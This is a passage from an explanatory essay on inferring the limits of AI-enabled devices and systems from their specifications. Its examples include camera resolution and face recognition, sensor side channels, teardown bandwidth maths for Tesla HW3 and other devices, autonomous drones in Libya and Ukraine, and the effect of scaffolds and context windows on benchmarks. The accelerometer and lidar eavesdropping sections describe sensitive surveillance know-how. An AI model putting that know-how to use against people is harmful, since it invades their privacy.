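Recognising a particular person takes much more detail. An international standard for security cameras sets out how many pixels should cover the width of a face. According to Axis' *Pixel density based on IEC 62676-4:2025* (2025), a human viewer needs 80 pixels to confirm that someone is a known person and 240 to establish an identity with high certainty.

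A camera with 3,840 pixels across and a 90-degree field of view covers a width of 2 × d × tan(45°), or 2d, at a distance of d metres, which gives 1,920/d pixels per metre. The table gives the distance beyond which the camera no longer meets each requirement, for a body 50 centimetres wide and a face 16 centimetres wide.

| Task for a human viewer | Pixels needed | Greatest distance |
|---|---|---|
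| Detect that something is there | 2 across the body | 480 m |
| Recognise it as a person | 8 across the body | 120 m |
| Tell a man from a woman | 13 across the body | 75 m |
| Confirm a known person | 80 across the face | 3.8 m |
| Establish identity with high certainty | 240 across the face | 1.3 m |

A camera's range depends as much on its lens as on its pixel count. With a 5-degree field of view, the same camera could confirm a known person at 88 metres instead of 3.8, so a specification that gives only the resolution sets no limit on distance.

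The thresholds also depend on judgement. The 2014 edition of the standard required only 250 pixels per metre to identify someone "beyond reasonable doubt", which the example camera provides out to 7.7 metres. Michael Meissner, the project lead for the new edition, explains in Euro Security's *New release of IEC 62676-4* (2025) that the old figure came from analogue television, and that forensic experts consider identification beyond reasonable doubt impossible. The new top category requires 1,500 pixels per metre, a figure that comes from passport photographs. Under this requirement, the same camera can be used for identification only out to 1.3 metres.

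### Measured face recognition

The standard's pixel requirements apply to people watching a screen, and software can do much better. Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues (*Peepers & Pixels*, 2025) showed 100 untrained people 320 pairs of police photographs and asked whether each pair showed the same man. One photograph in each pair was sharp. The researchers had shrunk the other until the pupils were between 30 and 5 pixels apart, then enlarged it again. They also gave the pairs to ArcFace, a face-recognition program. The distances below are for the example camera and a face with pupils 6.3 centimetres apart.

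| Pixels between pupils | Distance | People correct | ArcFace correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4 m | 66% | 97% |
| 20 | 6 m | 64% | 98% |
| 15 | 8 m | 58% | 100% |
| 10 | 12 m | 51% | 95% |
| 5 | 24 m | 36% | 27% |

At 12 metres people were guessing, but the program was nearly always right. Anyone who had taken human performance as the limit of what the picture contained would have been wrong. (ArcFace's 27% at 24 metres is odd, because reversing every answer would have scored 73%. The probable reason is that the researchers had deliberately chosen different men who looked alike and pictures of the same man that did not.)

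Shrunken police photographs are easier to match than real footage, which also has motion blur, compression and awkward angles. Komaty, Luevano and colleagues (2026), in *GaitFace*, filmed 70 volunteers from 100 metres away. With a zoom lens, the pupils were about 55 pixels apart, and four recognition models missed between 0.4% and 2.5% of true matches. Without the zoom lens, the pupils were about 4 pixels apart. For a camera on the third floor, the error rate was between 37% and 44% when the researchers balanced false matches against missed ones. Guessing would give 50%, so 37% suggests that the pictures still held a little information about identity, although the paper treats these results as chance.

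Face recognition from a ground-level camera without zoom improved when the researchers combined frames. With 40 frames of video and ten reference pictures of each person, the best models found about 80% of true matches. Each frame shows the face at a slightly different moment and position, so a limit worked out for one image does not apply to a video. The 80% may overstate the models' accuracy, though, because the researchers set the match threshold using a different collection of pictures, and false matches may have been more common than the 1% they intended.

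The number of pixels needed also depends on the task. Igene and colleagues calculated that their phone camera captured only about 6 pixels between the eyes at 100 metres. Their best model for that camera and distance still distinguished a bare face from a mask or a partly covered face 93% of the time.

### Better software on the same footage

Information that software fails to extract from a sensor's output can be mistaken for information the sensor never captured. The clearest evidence comes from the US standards agency NIST. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) compares the best face-recognition programs of 2015 and 2024 on the same sets of video, allowing the same number of false alarms. The share of people missed fell from 45% to 0% on footage from a luggage area, from 35% to 5% on an airport concourse, and from 62% to 20% on television journalism. The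 footage had not changed, so it must already have contained the information in 2015. An outsider who took the 2015 results as a limit on those cameras would have badly underestimated what software could recognize from their footage by 2024.

With a long lens and cooperative subjects, the 2024 programs could recognise people at 300 metres even through very turbulent air, but their accuracy dropped sharply at 650 metres and beyond. Moving air distorts the image before it reaches the camera, by an amount that can't be worked out from the camera's specifications. People also can't reliably tell by looking whether an image is too degraded for the software to recognise someone. *TransFIRA+* (2026) reports that many frames in a set of long-range surveillance videos, collected for a US intelligence research programme, look badly degraded but remain recognisable to modern software.

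Software can also recognise people without using their faces. In *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range*, Liu, Chimitt and colleagues (2025) tested their FarSight system on clips from the same programme in which the face was hidden, too small or otherwise unusable. FarSight used the way people walked to put the right person among its top 20 candidates 90.6% of the time, up from 48.6% for an earlier version. The database held 1,099 people, so 20 random guesses would succeed about 2% of the time. The complete system did much worse when it also had to reject strangers, missing 69% of the people it should have found when false alarms were held to 1%.

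A system with too few pixels to identify a face may therefore still be able to identify the person. But it can also be wrong to assume that a system will recognize people by their gait. When Komaty and colleagues tested existing gait-recognition models on their own footage, the best model picked the right person out of 70 less than 30% of the time on average.

### What specialists could not see in medical images

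Doctors do not learn to tell a patient's race from an X-ray, and nobody had known of a feature that would let them. In *Reading Race* (2021), Judy Gichoya and colleagues trained standard image models to predict patients' self-reported race. The version published in 2022 gives an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient of a given race than to a random patient of any other race, so guessing gives 0.5. The models also worked on images from other hospitals and on images that the researchers had cropped or added noise to. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, so the models were using more than body size.

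Photographs of the retina also turned out to contain unexpected information. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a model on pictures from about 284,000 patients. It predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97, although eye specialists had no known way of telling sex from these pictures.

Both results show that an image can contain information that experts cannot see. Assuming otherwise is much the same mistake LeCun made about text-only training. The results do not show that the information comes from the patient's body. In 2024 William Lotter found that the way hospitals take and process chest X-rays influences predictions of race, partly because of biases in how the datasets were assembled. A model that relied on traces of these processes might do worse at a hospital that takes or processes X-rays differently. The traces still count when an outsider asks what the image file can reveal,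 even though they don't come from the patient.

### Speech from motion sensors and a robot vacuum

Phones contain accelerometers, which measure movement, and apps can usually read them without asking permission. *Motion Sensor-based Privacy Attack on Smartphones* (2019) describes Spearphone, an attack in which an app uses the accelerometer to pick up vibrations from the phone's loudspeaker. The attack can reveal characteristics of the person at the other end of a call. *EarSpy* (2022) extends the idea to the much quieter speaker held to the ear, and *AccEar* (2022) reconstructs the audio itself without restricting it to a fixed list of words.

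A low sampling rate does not by itself rule out recovering speech from a sensor. A sensor that takes f readings a second can faithfully record only frequencies below f/2. Since 2021, Android has limited apps without a special permission to 200 readings a second, which leaves frequencies below 100 hertz, lower than most voices. But unless the sensor filters out higher frequencies before measuring, they appear in the readings as lower ones. At 200 readings a second, a 230-hertz tone produces the same readings as a 30-hertz one, but a program with a model of how voices sound may be able to infer which is more likely.

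Counting bits does not rule out speech either. At 16 bits a reading, the sensor produces 3,200 bits a second. Someone speaking 150 words a minute says about 15 characters a second, and English carries about one bit per character, so the words need only about 15 bits a second, roughly 1/200 of the sensor's output. Android's limit makes eavesdropping harder, but the data may still contain the words.

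Whether the sound reaches the sensor is a better basis for ruling out speech. In 2018 Abhishek Anand and Nitesh Saxena re-examined earlier claims that motion sensors could pick up nearby speech. A powerful loudspeaker affected the readings when it stood on the same surface as the phone, but live voices and smaller speakers, heard through the air, had no noticeable effect. If the vibration is too weak to change any reading, no software can recover the speech. Their result is strong evidence that speech carried through the air is too weak for the phones they tested, though a more sensitive accelerometer could detect it.

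Sensors not designed to record sound can also pick it up, so a specification that lists no microphone does not rule out detecting speech. Many robot vacuum cleaners navigate with a laser that measures the distance to nearby objects. In 2020 Sriram Sami and colleagues used the laser of a Xiaomi Roborock to detect the tiny vibrations that sound causes in household objects. They recorded more than 19 hours of speech and music played through loudspeakers. Their program identified spoken digits correctly about 91% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, and pieces of music about 90% of the time. Following an ordinary conversation would be much harder, and the laser has to stay on one object instead of sweeping the room.

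### A microphone missing from the specifications

Sometimes the published sensor list leaves out a sensor. In February 2019 Google told owners of Nest Secure, a home alarm system, that they could now talk to Google's voice assistant through the device, which required a microphone that the published specifications did not mention. Meyer (2019), in *Google Admits 'Error' After It Forgot to Tell Nest Secure Users*, quotes the company's reply that the microphone "should have been listed in the tech specs". Google said that the microphone had never been switched on and was there for future features such as detecting broken glass.

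HotHardware's *Google Put A Microphone In Nest Secure And Didn't Bother Telling Anyone* reports that Google added a mention of the microphone to the Nest Secure product page. A privacy group asked the US Federal Trade Commission to make Google sell Nest, according to Fortune (2019).

If Google's account is right, the alarm had not been listening, but a software update enabled it to listen without new hardware. Someone who had relied on the old specifications would therefore have been wrong to conclude that it was unable to. To rule out hearing, an outsider would have needed to know that the device contained no microphone and that none of its other sensors responded to sound, and a missing entry in a list of features did not establish either fact.

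## What does taking a device apart reveal about the AI inside?

A teardown, which means taking a product apart to identify its chips, memory and sensors, would have found the microphone that Google left out of the Nest Secure's specifications. The processor, memory and radio matter most for judging a product's AI. The processor and memory limit how large a model the product can run by itself, and how fast. The radio determines whether the product could be getting its answers from somewhere else.

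### From part numbers to limits

The investigator opens the case, lifts off any metal shields and reads the part numbers on the chips, most of which lead to a public datasheet. If the maker has removed the markings, a laboratory can X-ray a chip or dissolve its packaging and examine the silicon. The antennas and radio chips show which networks the product can join. An investigator who can copy the storage chip may get the software, which often reveals more than everything else if it is unencrypted. In the United States, outsiders can sometimes see inside a device without opening it, because the communications regulator publishes internal photographs of many products that contain a radio.

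The size of the memory gives the first limit:

parameters ≤ memory ÷ bytes per parameter

The second limit comes from the memory's bandwidth, which is how many bytes it can deliver each second. A language model usually has far too many parameters to keep on the processor itself, so the chip has to read them from memory again for every token it generates. Therefore

tokens per second ≤ bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

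Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots, cameras and drones, makes a good example. TechSpot gives its price as $249 and its speed as 67 trillion operations a second. It has 8 gigabytes of memory, which 128 data lines connect to the processor. Each line carries up to 6.4 billion bits a second, so the bandwidth is

128 × 6.4 × 10⁹ ÷ 8 ≈ 102 gigabytes a second

The table applies both limits to the example model with 8 billion parameters.

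| Bits per parameter | Size of the model | Fits in 8 GB? | Most tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 GB | No | – |
| 8 | 8 GB | No, because the operating system also needs memory | – |
| 4 | 4 GB | Yes | 25 |
| 2 | 2 GB | Yes | 51 |

The processor's speed would allow far more tokens. At two operations per parameter for each token, 67 trillion operations a second is enough for this model to generate about 4,200 tokens a second, so the chip would spend most of its time waiting for data from memory. The advertised operations per second are therefore a poor guide to how fast a device can run a language model.

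These limits are upper bounds. Real devices fall short of them because the chip also has to read stored data about the conversation so far, and memory rarely delivers its full rated speed. But an outsider can still set the bound too low by using the wrong rating. When Nvidia first sold the Orin Nano, its memory ran at 68 gigabytes a second. In December 2024, Nvidia released a software update that raised this to 102 on boards people already owned. A ceiling of 17 tokens a second for the 4-bit model, calculated from the original speed, would have been too low after the update, although the hardware had not changed. It is safer to use the highest speed the memory and processor can support than the speed the maker has chosen.

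### Ways around the limits

Compression loosens both limits, as the table shows, but rounding parameters to 4 bits can also reduce how many facts a model stores.

A mixture-of-experts model loosens only the second limit. Suppose a model has 12 billion parameters, of which 2 billion are active for each token. At 4 bits per parameter, it takes up 6 gigabytes, so it fits on the Orin Nano. The chip reads only 1 gigabyte per token, so it could generate up to 102 tokens a second. An outsider who assumed that the chip had to read the whole model for each token would have calculated a maximum of 17 tokens a second.

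Drafting several tokens at once, the shortcut that Nesov allowed for, loosens the second limit too. A small model drafts the tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass, so the device reads the large model's parameters only once for several tokens. One read also covers several tokens when the device processes a prompt or handles several conversations together.

A device can run a model too large for its memory by reading it from storage, but only slowly. A 128-gigabyte drive could hold 256 billion parameters at 4 bits each. If the drive reads 3 gigabytes a second, reading all the parameters takes 43 seconds, and an ordinary model would have to do that for every token. That is too slow for conversation, but it might be acceptable for a single answer that can wait overnight.

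A network link removes both limits, because the model can run in a data centre. Twenty tokens a second is about 80 characters, which even a very poor mobile connection can carry. But the link can't remove delay. A car travelling at 30 metres a second covers 3 metres while waiting a tenth of a second for a reply, and loses the reply in a tunnel. Limits worked out from a device's parts are therefore most useful for products that must react quickly or work without a connection.

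### The Rabbit r1

The Rabbit r1, a $199 handheld assistant released in 2024, depended on such a link. Its maker, Rabbit, advertised a "large action model" that would operate apps for the user. The device had a MediaTek Helio P35, a processor used in cheap phones, and 4 gigabytes of memory. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, would have filled that memory and left no room for the operating system. The device therefore could not run a large model itself, though Rabbit had never claimed that it did.

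In April 2024 Mishaal Rahman of the website Android Authority reported that the r1's whole interface appeared to be a single Android app. Rahman had installed the app on an ordinary Pixel 6a phone, set up an account and got answers from the assistant. Jesse Lyu, Rabbit's founder, replied that the r1 was not an Android app. Lyu said that its system and the large action model ran in the cloud, that the device ran a heavily customised version of Android, and that unofficial copies of the app would not be able to use the service.

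Both accounts can largely be true. Rahman's experiment undermined the idea that the assistant needed a new kind of device, since a phone had done the same job. But it could not show whether the large action model was as novel as Rabbit claimed, because that software ran on servers that owners could not inspect. Using the product was more informative on this point, since at launch it could operate only four outside services, including Spotify and Uber.

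### Tesla's third-generation computer

A car that drives itself can't rely on a data centre for every decision, so the limits of its own computer matter much more. In October 2016 Tesla announced that all the cars it was building had the hardware for full self-driving. Those cars had an Nvidia computer. In 2019 Tesla introduced its own, now known as HW3, and promised it free to customers who had paid for the self-driving software. By Tesla's own account, then, the 2016 statement was wrong, but the company made the same promise about the new computer. Customers relied on that promise when they paid up to $15,000 for the software, according to Electrek (2026).

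According to Tesla's published figures, each of the two chips in its HW3 computer performs 72 trillion operations a second and reads 68 gigabytes a second from memory. Someone who took the computer apart could have calculated the same bandwidth from the type of memory and the number of data lines.

An outsider in 2019 had no good way to tell from these figures whether the computer was powerful enough for a car to drive itself everywhere. No car had done so with a computer this size or smaller, and nobody knew the minimum computing power it would require. It was reasonable to conclude that Tesla's promise was a prediction about future software, whatever the company said about hardware.

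The figures did show that the chips would run one kind of software inefficiently. Each chip could do about 1,060 operations in the time it took to read one byte (72 trillion operations divided by 68 gigabytes). The image-recognition networks of the day suited this design because they apply the same parameters at thousands of positions in a picture. A transformer that generates one token at a time does only about two operations per parameter, so if each parameter took one byte, the chip would sit idle more than 99% of the time.

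Tesla's software later moved in that direction. On an earnings call on April 22, 2026, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that HW3 "simply does not have the capability to achieve Unsupervised FSD", meaning driving with nobody watching the road. *FULL TRANSCRIPT* (Alvarez, 2026) records the explanation that HW3 had an eighth of the memory bandwidth of its successor, AI4 (also called Hardware 4), and that for an autoregressive transformer "memory bandwidth is the choke point". Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026) reported that millions of cars, built from early 2019 to early 2023, were affected. Musk said that upgrading them would also mean replacing the cameras.

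The figure of one eighth doesn't match AI4's published bandwidth of 224 gigabytes a second, because 68 ÷ 224 is 0.30, a little under a third. Comparing one HW3 chip with both AI4 chips gives 0.15, which is closer to an eighth (0.125). An outsider could have concluded either that someone had carelessly counted the chips or that one of the published figures was wrong.

About 4 million Tesla cars have the HW3 computer. At Tesla's annual meeting on December 3, 2026, an owner asked about its low bandwidth. Musk answered that Tesla had intended HW3 to have a third of the bandwidth of the AI4 computer, but that it had only about an eighth, according to 凤凰网's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026). He blamed the design of a controller inside the chip, which Tesla had licensed from another company, and said the problem was like a hardware defect. He did not name the supplier or say when Tesla had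 found the fault.

An eighth of AI4's published 224 gigabytes a second is 28, or 41% of the 68 that Tesla had published. This assumes that AI4 reaches its own published figure. If it reaches only 80% of that, an eighth is about 22 gigabytes a second.

To see how the loss affects driving, suppose the software must make a new decision 20 times a second and the chip reads the whole network from memory each time.

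| Chip | Bandwidth | Largest network it can read 20 times a second |
|---|---|---|
| HW3, as Musk described it | 28 GB/s | 1.4 GB |
| HW3, as published | 68 GB/s | 3.4 GB |
| AI4, as published | 224 GB/s | 11.2 GB |

The published figure of 68 was still a true upper bound. Anyone who used it to conclude that HW3 could not run a 5-gigabyte network this often would have been right, by a wider margin than they knew. But it misled people who used it to argue that HW3 could run a 3-gigabyte one. A teardown would not have corrected them, because the memory parts were as described and the fault was in the chip that read from them. Finding the fault would have required a speed test on the computer itself, where Tesla does not let owners run their own programs.

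Musk's explanation doesn't establish whether HW3 would have been good enough without the fault. 凤凰网 notes that Tesla had previously blamed the shortfall on self-driving needing more computing power than expected, which would have been a problem even at 68 gigabytes a second. Musk had already given the figure of an eighth in April, so Tesla apparently knew the real bandwidth at least seven months before he explained it. In October, between those two statements, Tesla skipped a popular shareholder question about HW3 upgrades on its earnings call (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*).

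The prospects for owners of HW3 cars have changed repeatedly. Musk proposed a free upgrade in 2024, according to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla HW3 vehicles can’t achieve Unsupervised FSD* (2026). In April 2026 he offered either a discounted trade-in or a new computer and cameras, installed in small dedicated factories. After the December meeting, Schock (2026) wrote in *Tesla HW3* that the replacement plan was practically dead, leaving owners with a discount on a new car or a transfer of their software. WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026) mentions the threat of lawsuits.

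HW3 cars can still do a lot. On the April call, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, promised a distilled version of the AI4 software for HW3 cars, with basically the same features. These cars have since received a reduced version that requires a driver's supervision. Supervised and unsupervised driving differ mainly in how often the system makes a serious mistake, and a parts list doesn't include an error rate.

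The same caution applies to Tesla's claim that AI4 is sufficient. By April its Robotaxi service was operating in Austin, Dallas and Houston, which is some evidence that the claim is true in selected places. Musk guessed that month that unsupervised driving would come to customers' cars by the end of 2026, but in October the company was promising it for the following year.

Bandwidth may be holding back the next computer as well. *Tesla Scraps AI4.5 Self-Driving Chip as Memory Squeeze Bites* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Tesla dropped a planned chip, AI4.5, because it could not move data fast enough. Tesla has not confirmed this. The chip was to have twice the memory of AI4 but only about 10% more bandwidth. AI4 has 16 gigabytes per chip (Ro, 2026, *Tesla admits HW3 isn't enough for FSD*), so AI4.5 would have had 32. At 20 decisions a second, it could have read only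 about 12 gigabytes per decision, so the rest of the memory would have been useful only for data the software did not need at every step.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

For weapons, the question is often whether a machine or a person chose the target. A weapon's equipment can show that a machine could have chosen it, but this doesn't prove that one did.

In March 2021 a panel of experts reported to the UN Security Council on the civil war in Libya. The panel wrote that during an offensive near Tripoli a year earlier, drones and autonomous weapons such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2 had hunted down retreating troops. It said the autonomous weapons had a "fire, forget and find" capability, meaning they needed no connection to an operator after launch. Several news outlets took this as the first time a robot had hunted people on its own.

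The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel had not quite said this. The Kargu-2 is a small four-rotor drone that dives at its target and explodes. It can select human targets with machine learning, but an operator can also fly it by hand. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the passage alongside two experts' readings of it. Zachary Kallenborn thought the report "heavily implies" that machine learning was used in the attack. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that the drone could be used autonomously, "but we don't necessarily know if it was". He added that the fighting also involved long-range missiles and howitzers, so it was hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

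McDonald's argument is stronger. The panel gave good reason to think the weapon could attack without a link, but the passage offers no evidence of how it was set that day. Kallenborn explained why such evidence is hard to get: "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually."

The manufacturer's statements do not help much. STM had advertised that learning algorithms on board let the Kargu-2 act against vehicles and people. After the UN report, it denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. A company has reasons to exaggerate a product's abilities in a brochure and to understate them after a UN investigation. Someone who recovered a Kargu-2 and its software could test the denial by checking whether the software allows a strike without an operator's approval. To learn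 what happened in Libya, they would also need a drone from that battle that had kept a log.

A later claim describes how drones were used and not just their equipment, but it relies on the word of a company that makes such drones. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays the Ukrainian manufacturer's account of a test near Bakhmut two years earlier, in which ten drones flew off with instructions to destroy whatever they met and killed two Russian soldiers.

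### Nvidia computers in Russian drones

Ukrainian investigators have examined wreckage of the V2U, a Russian attack drone that first appeared in combat in February 2025, and Ukraine's military intelligence agency published its parts that June. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) lists a good camera, a laser sensor facing the ground, a 128-gigabyte drive, a satellite-navigation receiver and an Nvidia Jetson Orin module. The agency inferred that the drone navigates by comparing the camera's view with pictures on the drive, which would let it fly where jamming blocks satellite signals. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) quotes the agency as saying that the drone could also "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence".

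The V2U's parts are fairly good evidence that it navigates by images, since a drone has little other use for a camera, a stock of terrain images and a laser pointed at the ground. They are much weaker evidence that it selects its own targets, because it also had a mobile-network router with a Ukrainian SIM card, through which an operator could watch the camera feed and steer. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* says it was unclear what the Russians had trained the drones to attack. Recognising a tank is easy, but both armies also travel in civilian cars, which software would struggle to tell from anyone else's.

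An attack in May 2025 illustrates the uncertainty. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist who has inspected captured V2Us, reported that seven V2Us circled above the village of Velykyi Burluk and then dived at cars near a parcel office and people at a market. John Hardie, writing in Long War Journal, suggests that the software may have mistaken civilians for soldiers, or that its makers may have programmed it to treat civilian cars as targets. A human could also have chosen the targets over the drones' mobile link, and the hardware is consistent with all three explanations.

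The Jetson module reveals little about whether the drone can target automatically. A small network for finding vehicles in pictures may have 3 million parameters. At one byte per parameter and 30 pictures a second, it needs 0.09 gigabytes a second, which is less than a thousandth of the Orin Nano's bandwidth. A cheap phone could run it. Automatic targeting is therefore possible with or without the module, which could also be there for navigation or video processing. When Ukrainian intelligence found a Jetson in a Geran-2, a larger Russian attack drone, United24 Media wrote only that the unit "is believed to enable" target recognition.

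Reports also tend to give just the name "Jetson Orin", which covers modules with 4 to 64 gigabytes of memory, a sixteenfold difference in the largest model the drone could hold. One account calls the board that carries the V2U's module the Leetop A603, and others call it the A203.

The strongest case so far comes from Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, where a small Russian drone called a Molniya killed three civilians at a petrol station on July 6, 2026. Kramer (2026) reported the investigation for The New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Air-defence commanders first suspected autonomy because the drones had Jetson modules and no antennas. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called the module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI.

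The missing antenna seems better evidence than the module. A drone with no means of contact can't have a human steering it at the last moment, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) adds that none of the roughly six drones in the group was transmitting. Some drones are controlled through a fibre-optic cable instead, but neither account mentions one. The lack of a pilot does not show that the drone chose anything, because a missile flying to fixed coordinates has no pilot either.

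The module was not encrypted, and its software filled that gap. Ukrainian officials said they found terrain images for navigation and code listing the kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack, such as propane tanks. They concluded that people had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where it then picked its exact target. If the officials read the code correctly, there is good evidence that the drone chose its target automatically.

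This evidence still depends on one side in the war. Reporters saw debris from two other drones and photographed the modules, which Nvidia confirmed were Jetson Orins. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The account of the code comes from the officials, and publishing the code would let others check that account.

A list of target types also doesn't show how reliably the drone recognises them. This drone hit a wall on its way to the petrol station. To learn how often it mistakes something else for a propane tank, investigators would have to run the recovered software on test pictures and count the errors.

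## Do the listed tools, context window and running budget set a limit?

Most people use AI systems over a network and can't inspect the hardware. The description they get usually lists the tools the system can use, how much text it accepts, and how much running compute a customer can buy. The first two mainly limit a single call, in which the model reads one input and writes one output. A system can make as many calls as its owner pays for, so they limit the system much less than they limit the model.

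### The same model in different scaffolds

A scaffold controls what goes into each model call and what happens to the output. A simple coding scaffold sends the model a bug report, runs the command the model writes, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. It repeats this, with the model's parameters unchanged, until the model's output marks the task as finished or the budget runs out.

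The choice of scaffold made a large difference to models from 2024. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs from public software projects, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 33.6% of the bugs in one scaffold and 53.6% in another, according to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a wider gap for the same model, from 33% with little elicitation to 62.2% with a lot. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a preregistered comparison of five models on GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, in which changing the scaffold moved a model's score by up to 28 points.

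Newer models seem to depend less on the scaffold, at least for programming. The survey gives a range of 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 on SWE-bench, and part of that gap may come from comparing two different models. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a better-controlled test in which three open models attempted 642 tasks in three scaffolds. The scaffold accounted for 0.3% of the variation in success, the model for 2.7% and the task for 32%.

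These percentages understate the scaffold's importance. If one of the three scaffolds lowered every model's success rate from 50% to 43%, it would account for only about 0.4% of the variation. One model, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one scaffold than in the other two. The scaffold also affected token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, so on the same budget it would solve half as many tasks in the second.

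A longer list of tools does not necessarily mean a more capable system. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a case in which cutting a model's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. It also reports that Grok 4 scored 14 to 16 points higher on SWE-bench Verified in its developer's own scaffold than in a public one. An outsider who tested Grok 4 only in the public scaffold would have underestimated it.

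The right tool can still help a lot. In *From Proof to Program* (2025), access to a code interpreter, which runs programs the model writes, improved final answers by up to 19.3 percentage points. The models' written reasoning became shallower, but that does not matter for estimating which problems the system can solve. Epoch AI similarly compares o3 with and without tools, and the scores clearly differ even though the training compute is the same.

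Scaffolds affect the ranking of models more on some benchmarks than on others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely rankings agreed across scaffolds, with 1 meaning full agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard and 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, although the second figure is very uncertain (with a range from almost 0 to 0.58). An upper bound on a model's capabilities has to hold in the best scaffold anyone could build for the task, and scores from a few existing scaffolds cannot establish that.

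### How much of the context window a model can use

The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one call. It is an upper bound on what the model can read at once, but people often also assume the model can use that much text well.

Earlier tests showed that the advertised context window was a poor lower bound on how much text a model could use well. In 2024, Hsieh and colleagues tested 17 models on RULER, which includes finding phrases hidden in long texts. Nearly all the models had advertised windows of at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half performed satisfactorily at that length. In 2025, Modarressi and colleagues made the search harder with NoLiMa, in which the question and the hidden sentence share almost no words. For example, the text says that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks who has been to Dresden. GPT-4o's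 score fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, a quarter of its advertised window.

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, report that frontier models can now reliably find one hidden phrase in texts of over a million tokens. Models still have trouble when the answer depends on nearly everything in the text. On OOLONG, which requires a model to classify almost every line and combine the results, GPT-5 scored 44 out of 100 with 131,000 tokens of text, about half its window of 272,000. The researchers also wrote questions about pairs of lines, for which the work grows much faster than the text because 1,000 lines form 499,500 pairs. GPT-5 scored 0.1 on these questions with only 32,000 tokens.

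Some models fail at far shorter lengths. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, asked 205 models to count the identical items in a string. The typical model stopped giving the exact number at about 50 items, after using 0.045% of its context window, and the best stopped at 627. Across models from successive years, the median window grew about 80-fold while the median counting limit grew 1.6-fold.

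Letting the models reason first did not raise the median limit, even though it used 224 times as many tokens. Dai and Fan attribute this to the items being all alike, so a model cannot tie a note such as "30 so far" to a place in the string. The limit also depends on the symbols used. One model could count 89 letters separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs. Dai and Fan do not claim that a model that counts badly will also do badly at long practical tasks.

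### Inputs longer than the window

The context window limits how much text a model can process in one call, but a system can work through a longer text in several calls. The most common method is compaction, in which the model summarises what it has read whenever the window fills and continues from the summary. Compaction loses details that turn out to matter later, because a summary of limited size cannot keep everything in a long text. An architecture with a fixed-size memory cannot answer every question about a long input for the same reason.

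A recursive language model keeps the original text instead. The scaffold stores the text as a variable in a programming environment and gives the model only the text's length and opening. The model then writes a program that searches the text, cuts it into pieces and calls a language model on each piece. The program stores the answers as further variables and can combine them in any way. Because the final answer can also be a variable, it can be longer than the model's output limit.

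Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of using GPT-5. In the first task, the system answers questions using 1,000 documents that total 6 to 11 million tokens, at least 22 times GPT-5's context window. The second is the task about pairs of lines.

| Set-up | Score on 1,000 documents | Score on pairs of lines |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0 (input does not fit) | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 70.5 | 0.1 |
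| Coding agent with the text in a file | 94.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive model, one level of calls | 91.3 | 58.0 |
| Recursive model, three levels of calls | 92.0 | 76.0 |

An outsider who had used the 272,000-token window to rule out the first task would have been badly wrong. That task did not require recursion, since an ordinary coding agent did slightly better without it once the text was in a file. Recursion mattered for the pairs test, though it had only 20 questions. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to compaction, because the researchers had a much smaller model write the summaries to save money.

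Going beyond the context window was not especially expensive. The recursive model with one level of calls cost an average of $0.99 per question on the document task. Zhang and colleagues estimate that having the smaller GPT-5-mini read every document would cost $1.50 to $2.75.

A program can also get around the counting limit if it can read the original text. Dai and Fan asked two models to copy a string of identical items into a tool call, and both began making mistakes after a few hundred items. A tool that depends on the model's copy would therefore count the wrong string. If the scaffold holds the string as a variable, a one-line program can count a million items. Whether the system can count a long string therefore depends on where the scaffold keeps the text, which product descriptions seldom mention.

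A scaffold can improve a model's performance on one task and worsen it on another. On a benchmark of long reasoning problems, the recursive scaffold raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7% to 50.6%, but lowered its score on the mathematics problems from 26% to 5.6%. When the researchers added hints on how to divide up the problems, the overall score rose to 65.6% and the mathematics score to 32%. Testing only the first version of the scaffold would have made the model look worse at mathematics than it was without one.

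### The Tower of Hanoi

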